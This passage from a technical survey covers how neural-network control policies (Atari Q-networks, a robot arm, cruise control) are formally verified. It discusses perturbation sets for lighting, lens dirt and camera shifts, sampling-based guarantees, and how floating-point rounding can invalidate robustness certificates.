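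If the resulting range of probabilities is too wide, the method splits the set of states and tries again. It then combines the ranges into an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. With a three-hour limit, Bacci and Parker typically reached 20 steps for the bouncing ball, 7 for cruise control and 6 for an inverted pendulum.

They proved that the ball could not fail within its 20 steps, and bounded the pendulum's failure probability at 0.057. For cruise control, the bound ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the method's settings, so the higher figures are presumably due more to loose sets than to real danger. The lowest bound took about two and a half hours to compute.

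An Atari game also has an update function and an observation function, but not in a form these methods can use. The state is the contents of the console's memory, and the update function is the game's machine code. The observation function is the video hardware followed by the conversion to a small greyscale image. An emulator can run these functions for one state at a time, but a MIP needs formulas that hold for a whole set of states. The method of Bacci and colleagues supports linear, piecewise linear, polynomial and transcendental formulas. Machine code that branches on individual bits could in principle become a very large set of such constraints. The solver would then have to combine them with the DQN's 21,632 ReLUs, compared with at most 128 in these experiments, for every action and direction at every step.

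### Image changes that pixel norms miss

The perturbation sets behind the Atari certificates limit changes to pixel values, but many real disturbances are small in other ways, such as an object moving slightly. Suppose a white ball of two by two pixels moves one pixel to the right on a black background. Two pixels turn black and two turn white, so the ℓ1 distance is 4, which is 400 times the radius in the Q\*bert experiment. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, and an ℓ∞ set of that radius contains every possible image, so an agent could have a certificate only if it chose the same action for every image.

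Changes in lighting cause a milder version of the same problem. For example, an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 doesn't cover a screen that is two grey levels brighter. Sets defined by pixel norms also contain patterns of faint noise that a real camera would be unlikely to produce.

One remedy is to define the set by a few meaningful quantities. For lighting, the disturbed image can be

x = (1 + c)x₀ + b,

where x₀ is the clean image, c changes the contrast and b changes the brightness. Since x₀ is fixed, this is linear in b and c, and a MIP can include it directly. Letting b range from −0.1 to 0.1 covers shifts of up to 25 grey levels. If the light is steady, all four frames share the same b and c, so the search has two input variables instead of 28,224. The verifier can then split the input region effectively, because cutting both ranges into ten parts gives only 100 pieces. (Pixels that would go below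 black or above white need an extra constraint with a bend, like a ReLU.)

A speck of dirt on the lens can also be described exactly. If it covers ten by ten pixels, those 100 pixels can take any value while the others stay fixed, and the speck looks the same in all four frames. It can be in any of 75 × 75 = 5,625 positions on an 84 by 84 image, so the verifier needs either a separate mixed-integer program for each position or binary variables to select one.

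Movement is harder to describe because pixels depend on position in a complicated way. A verifier can try every position, as CARRL did in Pong, or generate the images with a second network, as in the aircraft taxiing benchmark. A certificate for any of these sets covers only the changes that the set describes, so a certificate for changes in lighting doesn't cover dirt on the lens.

### A set inside the network

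A verifier can also define the perturbation set over the network's internal representation of the image. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated robot arm that acts on camera images. The disturbance rotates one camera by up to 1 degree around each axis and moves it by up to 1 millimeter in each direction.

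A fixed image network turns the views from two cameras into 1,024 numbers, and a linear layer compresses these to 32. A smaller network computes the arm's movements from those 32 numbers. Huang and colleagues measured how much random camera shifts changed the 32 numbers, and took the 95th percentile of the largest change, 0.240. Their perturbation set lets each of the 32 numbers vary by that amount. They computed an enclosure, a set guaranteed to contain every resulting movement, and trained the smaller network to keep the enclosure narrow.

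The enclosure was typically about 16 times as wide as the largest deviation an attack found inside the same set. The true range lies between the two. For networks trained in three other ways, including against PGD attacks, the ratio was more than 500. As with the Atari agents, the enclosure was informative only for networks trained for tight bounds.

The enclosure covers every point in the 32-dimensional set, but some camera shifts fall outside that set. In one of three training runs, the shift stayed within the set for only 76% of the test starts. Huang and colleagues therefore base their main guarantee on sampling. For each of 200 starting positions, they drew one random camera shift and recorded the largest change it caused in the arm's commands. The second-largest of these 200 values is the limit for a new start and a new random shift, and it holds with probability at least 99%. The median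 limit over three runs was 0.111 with the new training and 0.191 with ordinary training.

This guarantee covers typical camera shifts, so a rare shift within the allowed range may still cause a larger change. It also covers only 16 recorded states per start, all from runs without a disturbance. If a shifted camera makes the arm move differently, the arm can reach states outside that sample. An unstable frame creates the same gap in a game.

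A Q-network could use the same design, with a MIP checking the margins over the 32-dimensional set. The search would involve only the layers after the compression. But the compression has to preserve what the agent needs. Huang and colleagues required a success rate of at least 85%, both with and without camera shifts, and their agents reached it on only three of ten tasks. Without the compression, the best agent on their main task succeeded only about half the time.

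### Rounding errors in the deployed network

A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate a certificate. They tested MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, on classifiers of digits and small color photographs.

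Jia and Rinard started with certified images and dimmed each one until the verifier could only just certify it. Within the dimmed image's perturbation set, they found an image with almost the smallest possible margin, then randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 to try to make the deployed network give a different label. They tried this on 64 images with each of five common implementations of convolution, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 used Winograd convolution, which is fast but has larger rounding errors. A typical certificate is much less likely to fail, because they deliberately chose images at the edge of robustness.

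A failure of this kind can still make a Q-network agent choose a much worse action. One action's Q-value may exceed another's by 0.5 on the clean frame but by only 0.0000001 at the worst point in the perturbation set. If rounding reverses their order there, the agent takes the second action and loses 0.5 in value, as measured on the clean frame.

Requiring a larger margin, as suggested earlier, reduces this risk. But Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary threshold guarantees nothing, especially if an attacker supplies the network and can rescale its outputs. The threshold has to exceed a proven bound on the implementation's rounding error.

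That limit depends on details such as the order of additions. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts the two large numbers first. Parallel hardware can vary this order, so the same network and image may produce slightly different outputs, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity note in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior in response, which misled every verifier they tested. Ordinary training would not produce such a network, but someone who downloads a network with its certificate can't rule out that it was built this way.

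Some tools analyze the network's program code, including its rounding, but they are far less mature. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems. The tool with the most correct answers got 375 right and 69 wrong, and left the rest undecided.

Jia and Rinard also recommend networks with heavily rounded weights and activations, such as binarized networks, because exact verification can then match the deployed computation. In a binarized network, sums of +1s and −1s are exact in single precision up to about 16.8 million. Lazarus and Kochenderfer's Q\*bert networks have only part of this advantage, because their first layer adds and subtracts pixel values that need not be whole numbers, and every layer has a scaling factor. Their 65 certificates therefore still assume exact arithmetic.
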